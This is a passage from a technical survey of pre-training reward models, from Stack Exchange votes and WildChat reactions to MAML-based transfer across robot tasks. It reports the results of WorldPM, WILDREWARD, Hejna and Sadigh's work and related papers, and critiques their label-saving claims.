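Each comparison now contains the same text twice, so the model learns which tag suits a text without ranking A and B. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models that had learned from tags were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than models that had learned from ranked pairs. After 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points.

The researchers think that pre-training on a detailed ranking can make fine-tuning harder. If voters on a mathematics site prefer terse proofs and the new task calls for patient explanations, fine-tuning first has to undo the order the model has learned. Pre-training on a coarse split between good and bad leaves less to undo. To test this, they gave 676 two-letter symbols an arbitrary order and fine-tuned models to predict which of two symbols came first. They had first pre-trained some of the models on the same order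 after 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and one on tags that marked only whether a symbol belonged to the top half. More swaps made fine-tuning less efficient, and beyond a certain point pre-training was worse than none. The tags worked about as well as a moderately scrambled order. Tags are therefore a safer choice for developers who don't know how closely the votes match the task, though a ranking close to the right one would still be better.

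The researchers also added a second loss during pre-training, which trained the model to predict the better text word by word. With both losses, pre-training helped whether there were few fine-tuning examples or many. Without the second loss, it helped when there were few examples, but as the number grew the model eventually did worse than one with no pre-training, as in the invented table of label savings earlier. Pre-training only to predict the text did about as well as no pre-training, so the gain came from combining the two losses. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to compare texts learns shortcuts such as text length, and that predicting the words forces it to use more of the content.

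### Gains by model size and number of labels

The researchers measured the saving by fine-tuning models with and without the forum stage on seven datasets. One covered people's choices between summaries, one the most sensible continuation of an event, and five moral judgements. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the mixture of all three websites clearly raised average accuracy for the models above about one billion parameters (2.7, 13 and 52 billion). The four smaller models showed no visible gain. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. For the largest model, most of the benefit came below roughly 10,000 pairs, although its final accuracy was often higher too.

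Only the summaries resemble the feedback that developers usually collect, so the average over seven datasets is a loose estimate of how much the stage reduces the need for human preference labels. The pairs also differed from that feedback because people had written both texts. When the researchers replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model, transfer improved greatly on event continuations and somewhat on summaries, but not consistently on moral judgements. This is probably because the continuation and summary datasets contain text written by models, while the moral ones do not. *LLUMI* (2026), a system that helps people write supportive replies on mental health forums, used both kinds of pair in its first round of preference training. Of the 4,390 pairs, some were ranked by Reddit votes and others compared popular human replies with replies from the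 model.

Anthropic, the AI company where Askell and colleagues worked, soon made the forum stage routine. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers trained their language models on forum votes before fine-tuning them on crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies.

### Which forum, and which subject

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with newer models and far more fine-tuning data. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested it without fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first row covers choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The second covers questions with a known correct answer. In the third, GPT-4 labelled most pairs and people checked them. The last two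 rows are general tests of reward models that cover chat, reasoning and safety.

| Test | Stack Exchange | Its mathematics site only | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors' choices | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Known correct answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

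The reward model trained on Stack Exchange outperformed those trained on the other two forums on every test. It also outperformed ArmoRM, an existing reward model of similar size trained on purpose-made preference data, on the first and third tests, but did worse than ArmoRM on the others.

Training on pairs from the mathematics site alone worked almost as well as training on pairs from the whole network, and better on RM-Bench. Pairs from the programming site, and from all the remaining sites together, gave similar results. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. But Reddit and Quora gave weak results, so the models may be learning the habits of Stack Exchange voters more than the preferences of people in general. All the Stack Exchange sites share voting rules and strict moderation, and a model may learn from any of them that a good answer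 addresses the question and is correct.

The size of the vote gap mattered little. The researchers trained separate models on pairs whose net votes differed by 1 or 2, by 3 to 5, by 6 to 10, and by more than 10. The models' accuracy in predicting Arena visitors' choices stayed between 62.3 and 63.1 per cent. The model trained on the widest gap scored 5.3 points higher than the one trained on the narrowest on RewardBench, but 4.1 points lower on RM-Bench.

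Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the votes with a strong existing reward model, dropping every pair in which it scored the less popular answer higher. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench accuracy from 69.0 to 85.4 per cent, but barely changed the result for Stack Exchange. Models trained only on the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter had rejected got about 80 per cent of RewardBench wrong. Wang and colleagues take the rejected votes as genuine preferences that conflict with the others, and argue for keeping them, but voter error would explain the result equally well. Filtering matters little for Stack Exchange, where sound votes evidently outweigh the rest, but a developer using Quora would do well to filter.

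### Where 15 million pairs helped

For the main experiment, the researchers collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They counted an accepted answer as one extra upvote and paired answers with any difference in votes. They describe their method as consistent with the tagged version from 2021, but the procedure they set out uses untagged pairs and only the preference loss. The models still transferred well, so neither the tags nor a second loss seems essential with larger models and more data.

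During training, they measured the loss on three types of test:

- Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that looks good but contains a planted error or misses the question. The loss fell steadily at all three model sizes.
- Objective tests pair right and wrong answers to questions about mathematics, code and general knowledge. The 1.5 billion model improved on none of them. The 7 billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, while the 72 billion model improved on all.
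- Subjective tests record which answer somebody preferred. At every size the loss soon stopped falling, and in some cases it rose.

The first two results fit how people vote on Stack Exchange. Answers that contain mistakes or address a different question tend to lose votes, so 15 million pairs contain a lot of evidence about correctness. A model can use that evidence on a hard problem only if it can tell whether the answer is right, which would explain why only the largest model kept improving.

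The model's growing confidence is one of several things that could hold back results on the subjective tests. Suppose people agree with the model's choice on 65 per cent of pairs. If the gap between the two scores is always 1, the average loss is 0.66. If further training widens every gap to 3 without changing any choice, the loss rises to 1.10, because each disagreement adds more to the loss. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also removed the effect by rescaling the scores to fit each test as well as possible, and more data still brought no improvement.

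Noisy labels are another possible explanation. The researchers show examples in which Arena visitors chose a false proof or broken code. But higher scores were still possible. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from purpose-made preference datasets, with no forum stage, agreed with the visitors' choices 65.5 per cent of the time. Training on the same number of Stack Exchange pairs gave 62.8 per cent.

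### Testing the explanation by style

The researchers argue that the model loses marks on subjective tests because the judges favour long, heavily formatted answers and the model gradually stops favouring them. Their training records support the claim about the model. Early on, it was right on 82 per cent of held-out forum pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57 per cent of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. With more training, the first figure stayed level and the second rose. Length influenced the model's choices more than the voters' throughout, but the difference shrank with more data and larger models.

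Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, had found the same early dependence on length in a model trained on 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs, whose scores correlated with answer length at 0.55. Balancing the training pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation but lowered accuracy from 70 to 61.9 per cent. Scores correlated more strongly with length, at 0.72, in a reward model trained on WebGPT, a set of answers that people had compared specifically for AI training. The researchers then trained a policy on each reward model and compared answers of similar length from before and after. With the forum model, 53 per cent of the rise in reward remained, against 2 per cent with the WebGPT model. Part of the difference arose because the forum policy's answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

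To test whether style explains the subjective results, Wang and colleagues adjusted for it. For a pair of answers, let $D$ be the difference between the model's two scores and let $Z$ hold the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They calculated each style difference as a proportion of the total, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens differ in length by $(300-100)/(300+100)=0.5$, before a final normalisation. They then predicted the judge's choice from

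$$R=\alpha D+\beta Z$$

and fitted the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the test's own labels. Fitting $\beta$ gives every model credit for the judge's taste in style, so what remains reflects how well its scores capture everything else.

The adjustment greatly changed the results for Arena visitors and GPT-4, and its effect grew with training, as it should if the explanation is right. It also put the 72 billion parameter model ahead of the 7 billion one, except on GPT-4's labels, where the larger model stayed slightly behind. But it barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, a dataset that trained annotators labelled under detailed guidelines, and the loss there had also stopped falling. Even after the adjustment, more forum data didn't improve results on any of the subjective tests. Style therefore explains much of why larger models seemed not to help, but not why more data didn't help. The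 researchers leave that question open and suspect that forum voters and the judges also disagree about other qualities.

A further experiment used the forum-trained models to pick the best of 256 answers from a language model, and another language model judged the picks. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose judging instructions favor concise answers, results improved up to about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose instructions don't mention length, the 72-billion-parameter model peaked at 600,000 pairs. The difference again points to style as a cause, though the two benchmarks also differ in their questions and in how carefully the judge has to reason.

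### Fine-tuning on 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs

The forum stage is meant to prepare a model for fine-tuning, so the more important comparison is between fine-tuned models with and without it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on three existing datasets: about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, 100,000 from UltraFeedback and 800,000 from RLHFlow. They describe all three as human preferences, although GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings. The table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model, adjusted for style, first without the forum stage and then with it.

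| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors' choices | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
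| Misleading answers (RewardBench) | 84.9 → 87.3 | 84.5 → 83.0 | 84.2 → 84.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |
| Average change over all 18 tests | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Tests on which accuracy fell | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The large model's benefit had almost disappeared by 800,000 pairs, and its accuracy fell on seven of the 18 tests. Each fall was under two points, and some may be due to chance because each setting had only one score. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 2.6 points with the smallest dataset, 1.2 with the middle one and 1.3 with the largest, where its accuracy fell on only one test. Its biggest loss was 2.3 points, on RewardBench's safety questions after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback.

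The forum stage may have cut the number of labels needed by more than a factor of ten, though this estimate is rough. Without the stage, the 72-billion-parameter model did better with 7,000 pairs than with 100,000 on five of the 18 tests. On 16 of the tests, the version with the stage and 7,000 pairs beat the version with 100,000 pairs and no forum stage. The datasets also differ in quality and subject, and HelpSteer2's annotators were unusually careful, so fine-tuning on growing portions of a single dataset would be a cleaner test.

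*WorldPM* prints the gains beside its scores as relative percentages, which look larger than differences in points. On RM-Bench code with 7,000 pairs, accuracy rose from 60.8 to 69.3 (8.6 points before rounding), and the printed gain is 14.08 per cent. The summary's "exceeding 5%" is also relative. Its figure of 4 to 8 per cent for in-house tests is in points, however, and describes three of the five tests. Those tests compared a policy trained with a reward model that had been through the forum stage with one whose reward model had not. The forum stage raised scores by 7.9 points on code, 5.0 on following instructions, 4.6 on creative writing, 2.3 on mathematics and 1.1 on open questions.

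The forum stage teaches a model, in part, to ignore length. After fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 per cent on OffsetBias without the stage and 82.4 with it, a gain of 18.6 points. With an adjustment for style, the scores were 78.9 and 86.6, a gain of 7.7 points. A simple correction for length and formatting could therefore also supply more than half of the original gain.

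Results with best-of-64 selection were similarly mixed. With RLHFlow, the forum stage lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's Alpaca Eval score from 53.2 to 51.0 and the 72-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted score from 57.0 to 55.6, but most other scores rose.

The largest gains are in mathematics, code and error detection. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can increasingly check such answers with rules and reference solutions, so they need reward models less there. Where no rule exists, the researchers expect better annotation to help more than further forum data. Still, the forum stage also helped somewhat with taste, as the fine-tuned model agreed with Arena visitors one to two points more often after it. The version fine-tuned on UltraFeedback has since been a baseline in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025).

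### Complaints and thanks in real chats

Chatbot users react to answers that a language model wrote for them, which are much closer to what a reward model has to judge than the human-written answers that Stack Exchange voters compare. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such reactions in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. If a user replies that the code doesn't run, that counts against the previous answer.

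Most follow-up messages contain no such signal. In a sample of 10,000, 82 per cent were neutral, 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive. The researchers used a language model to sort follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. To find more positive examples, they counted messages that built on an answer with interest as positive, and relabelled about 12,300 neutral cases that closely resembled a neighbouring positive exchange. They discarded the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000 labelled answers.

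These labels are less purely human than votes because a language model interpreted the users' reactions. When a message was unclear, the model's instructions also allowed it to label the answer positive or negative based on its own judgment of the answer's quality, so some labels may be AI feedback. From the researchers' figures, about 55,000 of the labels are positive, far more than explicit thanks could account for.

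Since each answer has its own label and no partner, the researchers did not use the Bradley–Terry loss. They numbered the four remaining levels 1 to 4 and trained the model to predict the probability that an answer's level $y$ exceeds 1, exceeds 2 and exceeds 3. The reward is

$$R=1+P(y>1)+P(y>2)+P(y>3)$$

An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 gets a reward of 2.6. Unlike comparisons, these labels fix a zero point, so scores can be compared across questions.

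The 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 per cent on the hard version of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The best of eight established reward models, some with 70 billion parameters, scored 62.8. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model did well because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. It scored lower than the best of the established models on RewardBench (86.0 against 95.1) and on Arena visitors' choices (62.5 against 64.6). Its Arena score was almost the same as that of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Stack Exchange votes.

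Users' reactions were a poor guide to refusals, because people often complain when a chatbot declines a harmful request, even if declining was right. The researchers had a language model look for such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3 per cent of the total. Without these corrections, the 4 billion model preferred a proper refusal of a harmful request in only 28.5 per cent of test pairs, compared with 90.4 per cent with them. But the corrections also made the model prefer refusals of harmless requests more often, which the researchers do not discuss. It preferred a helpful answer to a harmless request in 97.0 per cent of pairs without the corrections and 72.0 per cent with them. Anyone using this kind of data would therefore need to test the model on both harmful and harmless requests.

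With the same amount of data, models trained on reactions from ten times as many people were consistently more accurate. The researchers also used the 8-billion-parameter model's scores to train a policy. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using ArmoRM's scores.

Other work on such data has been less encouraging. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the content of users' feedback in WildChat and a similar collection to improve language models. This helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones. Clicks, copies and skips are more plentiful than written reactions but harder to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, note that a user who doesn't copy an answer hasn't necessarily rejected it,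 and that some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction. Their method estimates when the lack of a reaction is a rejection.

Peng and colleagues used their reward model without then fine-tuning it on preference labels. Their results therefore show that chat reactions can replace purpose-made labels on some tests, but not how much pre-training on those reactions would reduce the number of labels needed.

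## Pre-training on earlier robot tasks, 2022

A laboratory that has taught a robot several tasks usually still has recordings, policies or reward formulas from that work, which it can use in place of the votes that forum answers collect. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pre-trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, then fine-tuned it on a small number of labels for a new one. They expected this to work because robot tasks overlap. For example, data on opening windows and drawers could help a reward model learn about opening doors. The robot has the same kinds of observations and possible actions in every task, so a single network can score its behavior in all of them.

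### Where the comparisons can come from

The simplest source of labels is stored rewards. If the old recordings include the true reward at every step, a simulated teacher can use those rewards to label pairs of segments.

Some laboratories may have kept the policies but not the rewards. They could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain the policies' behaviour, and then label segments with that reward.

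Hejna and Sadigh also proposed a rule for labelling comparisons without a reward. To make comparisons for task $i$, researchers run the policies for task $i$ and for other tasks, and label behaviour from task $i$'s policy as better. If the task is to open a drawer, a segment from the drawer-opening policy is labelled better than one from the window-closing policy.

Like the 2018 rule that ranked an expert's segments above an imitator's, this rule can misrank short segments, such as one in which the drawer policy's arm is still crossing empty space. It also never compares two attempts by the same policy, so its labels provide little information about the difference between a good attempt and a nearly good one. A reward model might even fit the labels by learning to recognise each policy's habitual movements.

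The recordings included other tasks' policies, but in all the experiments a program labelled every pair by its stored true reward. Hejna and Sadigh's follow-up, *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), also used other tasks' policies to get poor behaviour and labelled the pairs with the benchmark's reward. These experiments therefore don't show how often the policy rule gives a correct label.

### Pre-training for quick adaptation

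Pre-training by minimising the average loss over pooled comparisons from all the earlier tasks fails when the tasks call for opposite judgements of the same behaviour, because the model learns a compromise that suits none of them. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed a different objective, known as MAML, which optimises the weights for performance after a few steps of training on a new task, regardless of how they perform before those steps.

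Hejna and Sadigh applied MAML to reward models. Write $\psi$ for the reward model's weights, $D_i$ for the comparisons from task $i$ and $L$ for the Bradley–Terry loss. The inner step makes a temporary copy of the weights and trains it on one task:

$$\psi_i'=\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi L(\psi,D_i)$$

The outer step measures the loss of each adapted copy and changes the original weights to reduce the total:

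$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\beta\nabla_\psi\sum_i L(\psi_i',D_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the sizes of the two steps. The inner step simulates fine-tuning, and the outer step improves the starting point for fine-tuning. Finn and colleagues used separate examples for the two steps, so the outer loss measures how well the adapted copy does on examples it has not trained on. Hejna and Sadigh's formula shows one dataset for both steps, but their settings list 32 comparisons for the inner step and another 32 for the outer step.

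A reward model with only two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows the difference from ordinary pre-training. It scores a robot at position $x$ as $\hat r(x)=uvx$, with $x=-1$ at the far left and $x=1$ at the far right. The goal is on the right in half of the earlier tasks and on the left in the other half. Every comparison is between a one-step segment at the far right and one at the far left, so the right segment's score minus the left's is $2uv$.

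In ordinary pre-training, this comparison appears equally often with each label. The average loss is lowest when $uv=0$, where the model gives both sides the same score and each a probability of 0.5. With $v=0$, the average loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ whether $u$ is 0.5 or 4, so ordinary pre-training doesn't favor either value of $u$.

Suppose a new task has its goal on the right, and the model gets one label, for the right-hand segment. With $v=0$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the inner step changes $v$ to $0.1u$ and leaves $u$ alone, which makes the gap $0.2u^2$. If $u$ was 0.5, the gap is 0.05 and the model gives the right-hand segment a probability of 0.51, barely above the 0.5 it gave before the label. If $u$ was 4, the gap is 3.2 and the probability is 0.96. A label for the left would have given the left-hand segment 0.96 instead. The loss after the inner step is 0.67 with the small $u$ and 0.04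 with the large one, so MAML's outer step raises $u$. The resulting model still gives both segments a probability of 0.5 before any label, but a single label is enough to make it strongly favor one side.

Finn and colleagues saw the same thing in larger networks. They trained one network on many sine waves of different heights and phases, then tested whether it could fit a new wave from five points. It could after MAML but not after ordinary pre-training. After MAML, it also continued the curve correctly into a region with no points. They also trained simulated robots to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. In some of their running experiments, ordinary pre-training gave a worse start than random weights.

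The robot-arm tasks in Hejna and Sadigh's main experiments contain this kind of conflict because the researchers hid the goal position from the robot. The same arm position can earn a high reward in one variation of a task and a low one in another. MAML is therefore a reasonable choice, but the researchers did not compare it with ordinary pre-training of the reward model, so we don't know how much of the benefit comes from MAML. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies MAML to reward models for language, treating each user as a separate task with only a few labels.

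### Going back to the pre-trained weights

On a window-closing task, the simulated teacher gave eight labels every 5,000 steps of policy training until it had given 200, over 25 rounds. In each round, the researchers reset the reward model to its pre-trained weights and adapted it to all the labels collected so far.

One reason for the reset is that MAML prepares a particular set of weights for quick adaptation. Training on some labels moves the model away from those weights, and pre-training did not prepare the new ones for further adaptation. The labels also change as the policy improves. Early ones compare clumsy movements far from the window, while later ones compare attempts that nearly close it. A reset lets the model fit both kinds together, starting from weights that are not already fitted to the early ones.

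The reset also keeps the effect of pre-training from fading over many rounds. It requires some extra computation but no extra labels. In each round, the researchers took up to 40 adaptation steps, stopping once the model predicted 95 per cent of the labels correctly. If it had not reached 95 per cent after 40 steps, they continued with an ordinary optimiser. With larger sets of labels, fine-tuning could therefore involve much more training than the brief adaptation that MAML prepares the model for.

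The researchers also ran a version that began with the pre-trained weights but never reset to them. It generally did better than PEBBLE, which had no pre-trained reward model, and worse than the version with resets. The two pre-trained versions also used different update rules, so the resets may not account for the whole difference between them.

### Ten earlier tasks and six new ones

The main test used Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles doors, drawers, blocks and other objects. Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten tasks and tested on six others. The six included Button Press, Drawer Open and Sweep Into because these were among the hardest tasks in the PEBBLE experiments. A simulated teacher supplied all the labels. The table gives the label budget for each new task, alongside the number of labels in a further set of PEBBLE runs.

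| New task | Labels with pre-training | Labels in the larger PEBBLE runs |
|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 10,000 |
| Button Press | 500 | 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 |

With pre-training, the policies succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. Their final performance matched that of policies trained directly on the true reward on every task except Button Press, where it was lower. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same small numbers of labels. With twenty times as many, it did about as well as the pre-trained method, so the researchers claim that pre-training reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of twenty.

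On Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, the pre-trained method reached nearly the same final performance with half the label budget (100, 250 and 1,250 labels, respectively). To choose which pairs to label, the researchers trained three reward models and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This helped considerably on Drawer Open, but on some other tasks it did no better than choosing pairs at random.

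### The cost of the pre-training labels

For each of the ten earlier tasks, the researchers set up 25 variations with different positions for the object and the goal. They recorded 52 episodes per variation. The correct policy produced 15 of these, policies for other variations of the same task produced 25, policies for entirely different tasks produced 10, and the last two consisted of random actions. From these recordings they drew 6,000 pairs of segments per variation and labelled them by true reward. The total is

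$$10\times25\times6{,}000=1{,}500{,}000\text{ labels.}$$

People working at the pace of the 2017 contractors would have needed about 1,500 hours to supply the pre-training labels, at a cost of around $10,800 at the wage assumed then. The six new tasks used 4,900 labels in total, compared with 98,000 in the larger PEBBLE runs, a saving of about 15,500 per task. If people had supplied the pre-training labels too, the method would have saved labels overall only after about 97 new tasks.

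The program could produce the labels with almost no extra work because Meta-World's designers had already written a reward formula for every task. *Meta-World* (2019) describes formulas built from parts for reaching, grasping and placing, which the designers shaped so that existing algorithms could learn each task. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Meta-World+* how much work the formulas took. The designers wrote one for picking up and placing an object, adapted it for the other tasks, and later replaced the whole set. Hejna and Sadigh also used the benchmark's scripted policies to make their recordings.

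The original formula for the pick-and-place task gave rewards of up to about 1,200 per step, while its replacement gives at most 10. Such changes of scale do not affect comparisons, since multiplying every reward in a task by 100 does not change which segment is better. This is an advantage over training the reward model to predict the reward directly, which Hejna and Sadigh mention as an alternative.

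They argue for learning from preferences because reward formulas are hard to write, saying that "constructing reward functions for an entire family of tasks is impractical". Yet their pre-training relied on formulas for ten tasks. The method therefore suits a laboratory that already has such formulas, or old human labels to reuse. A laboratory with neither would first have to write the formulas or collect the labels.

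### Trials with people

Hejna and Sadigh next replaced the simulated teacher with a person who knew both the benchmarks and preference learning. This person trained policies for two simple tasks, Point Mass (moving a dot to a goal) and Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a goal), and two Meta-World tasks, Window Close and Door Close, with two runs per method on each task. The budgets were 36 labels for Point Mass, 48 for Reacher, 64 for Window Close and 100 for Door Close. Labeling took between 22 minutes and an hour per task, including waiting while four policies trained in parallel.

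The researchers first had to change the procedure. A person often can't tell apart the pairs on which the three reward models disagree most, since they may differ only by a slight change in the arm's joints. The researchers therefore let the person skip a pair, though skips still counted against the budget, and chose half of the Meta-World pairs at random. They also trained the policy for longer between rounds to see more clearly what the current reward model was encouraging.

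Policies with a pre-trained reward model did better than PEBBLE on both simple tasks. Pre-training reduced the number of comparisons needed and also improved them. On the Meta-World tasks, the person skipped fewer pairs with the pre-trained model and disagreed with the benchmark's reward less often, probably because the model already rewarded the arm for approaching and moving objects, which made the clips easier to tell apart. Near the end of training on Window Close, for example, the person compared a closed window with one still open, while the pair from PEBBLE showed two similar arm positions.

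PEBBLE failed completely on Window Close but made some progress on Door Close. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE could find this strategy without any information about handles. The pre-trained reward model instead rewarded reaching for the handle first, a preference carried over from the benchmark. Hejna and Sadigh cite this as an example of pre-training constraining the reward model too much.

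Three more people with experience of robot learning then trained policies on Reacher, with 48 labels per policy. Pre-training beat PEBBLE for all four users. Performance stayed reasonably good when users agreed with the true reward on at least 75 per cent of pairs, and declined below that. Each user trained just one policy with each method, so this threshold is only a rough guide. All four users were specialists, so they may make fewer errors than the people who would eventually teach a household robot.

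### Distances on a real arm

The researchers tested policies on a real Franka Panda robot arm, which had to move its hand to a goal position or push a block to one. They had trained the policies in simulation, with up to 200 labels for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. The table gives the average final distance from the goal in centimetres.

| Task | With pre-training | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 | 10.5 |
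| Reach, second goal | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 | 28.0 |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 | 17.3 |

Pre-training reduced the average distance between the arm or block and its goal by between a third and two thirds in all four cases. But none of the averages met Hejna and Sadigh's definition of success, which is stopping within 2.5 centimetres of the goal for reaching and 5 for pushing. The results also varied widely. On the first pushing goal, the standard deviation was 17.5 centimetres, almost as large as the average distance.

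The reward models had again learned from simulated labels, 450,000 for reaching and about 300,000 for pushing. The labels for the new goals appear to be simulated too, since the paper marks its human-label budgets separately. This test therefore shows that the policies work to some extent on real hardware, but it provides little evidence about learning from people.

### How far the twentyfold saving holds

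The factor of twenty comes entirely from simulated labels. In the trials with people, both methods had the same budget, so those trials show that pre-training helped but not how many human labels it saved. Even in simulation, the researchers ran PEBBLE at only two budgets, one equal to the pre-trained method's and one twenty times larger. PEBBLE might have matched it with five or ten times as many labels, in which case the real saving would be smaller.

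PEBBLE was also the only other preference-learning method in the comparison, and the researchers ran it without its opening phase of exploration. They say this phase offered little improvement on robot-arm tasks. On a walking task, however, Lee and colleagues had found that exploration sped up learning and raised final performance. The omission matters for another experiment, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to run at a set speed. The pre-trained method levelled off after about 100 labels, and PEBBLE did not come close to matching it with 1,000. *SURF* achieved a sixfold saving over PEBBLE on one task without data from earlier tasks, so the advantage of pre-training over *SURF* would probably be well below twentyfold.

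The new tasks were also closely related to the old ones. Meta-World's rewards share the same parts, so a reward model trained to value reaching for one object has already learned much of the reward formula for the next. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses this overlap directly. It trains a reward model on pushing a block, pushing it past a wall, and carrying it over a wall, then transfers the model to the carrying task with the wall removed. Tasks in a real kitchen may not divide into shared parts as neatly.

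Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better than a pre-trained one if the new task is far outside the range of the earlier ones. They are also unsure how well adaptation would work with unreliable users or after a move from simulation to a real robot. They did not test how different a new task can be from the earlier ones before pre-training stops helping, and a developer has no simple way to measure that difference in advance.

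A later retest in *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method depends on the amount of pre-training data. They gave it 100 human labels on each of three earlier tasks, or two where fewer were available, and another 100 on the new task. It performed poorly on every task. They attribute this to the small number of earlier tasks and labels, and estimate that the original pre-training set had about ten thousand labels. Hejna and Sadigh's appendix reports 1.5 million, which is 5,000 times the 300 pre-training labels in the retest, so the difference in data was far larger than that estimate suggests. The result doesn't contradict the original experiments, but it rules out using MAML to pre-train on only a few hundred human labels from earlier tasks.

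Labels from an old task can also be used to produce pseudo-labels for a new one. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2023) matches trajectories from the two tasks so that those close together in one correspond to those close together in the other. It then labels each pair of trajectories in the new task with a weighted average of the labels on the matching pairs in the old task. Over ten combinations of old and new task, the transferred labels agreed with the true reward 75 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 63 to 87 per cent. When the reward model also estimated its own uncertainty, policies trained on these labels succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts, compared with 84 per cent for policies trained on correct labels.

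*PrefO2O* combines this matching with a pre-trained reward model. Wang and colleagues first train a network to represent trajectories using features that different tasks share, then match pairs using those features, giving less weight to doubtful matches. With 100 human labels per earlier task and none on the new one, their policies did as well as or better than policies trained on simulated labels for the new task. On a real arm, with ten trials per task, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes seven times and moved an object into a container six times, compared with two and one for *PEARL*. When the researchers removed the pre-trained reward model but kept the transferred labels, learning was slower at first but caught up on several tasks.

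## Learning from random, failed and unlabelled robot data, 2023 to 2026

Hejna and Sadigh's method needs stored rewards or human labels from earlier tasks, but most robot recordings have neither. A recording of a robot moving at random or dropping a cup, for example, doesn't include a rating of the behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to train reward models on such recordings. The model can learn to predict what each action will do, which requires no ratings. Researchers can also assume that the recorded behaviour is bad, or at least worse than a successful run, and label it accordingly, but the labels will be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

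### Predicting what an action does

A standard reward model scores each step from the state and the action, and learns about the consequences of actions only indirectly, through the labels. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which a walking robot regains its balance by swinging its left leg forward, but bending its right knee would also have worked. A network that has not learned that both actions lead to the same outcome treats them as unrelated, so it learns little from the label about bending the knee.

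In 2023, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, proposed a method called REED, short for "rewards encoding environment dynamics". It works as follows:

1. Take transitions from the policy's stored experience. Each consists of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. Encode the state and the action separately, then combine them into one list of numbers, $z$.
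3. Predict the encoded next state from $z$ with a simple network, such as a single linear layer.
4. Adjust the networks so that the prediction matches the encoding of the state that really followed.
5. Add a linear layer that turns $z$ into a reward, and train the reward model on preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.

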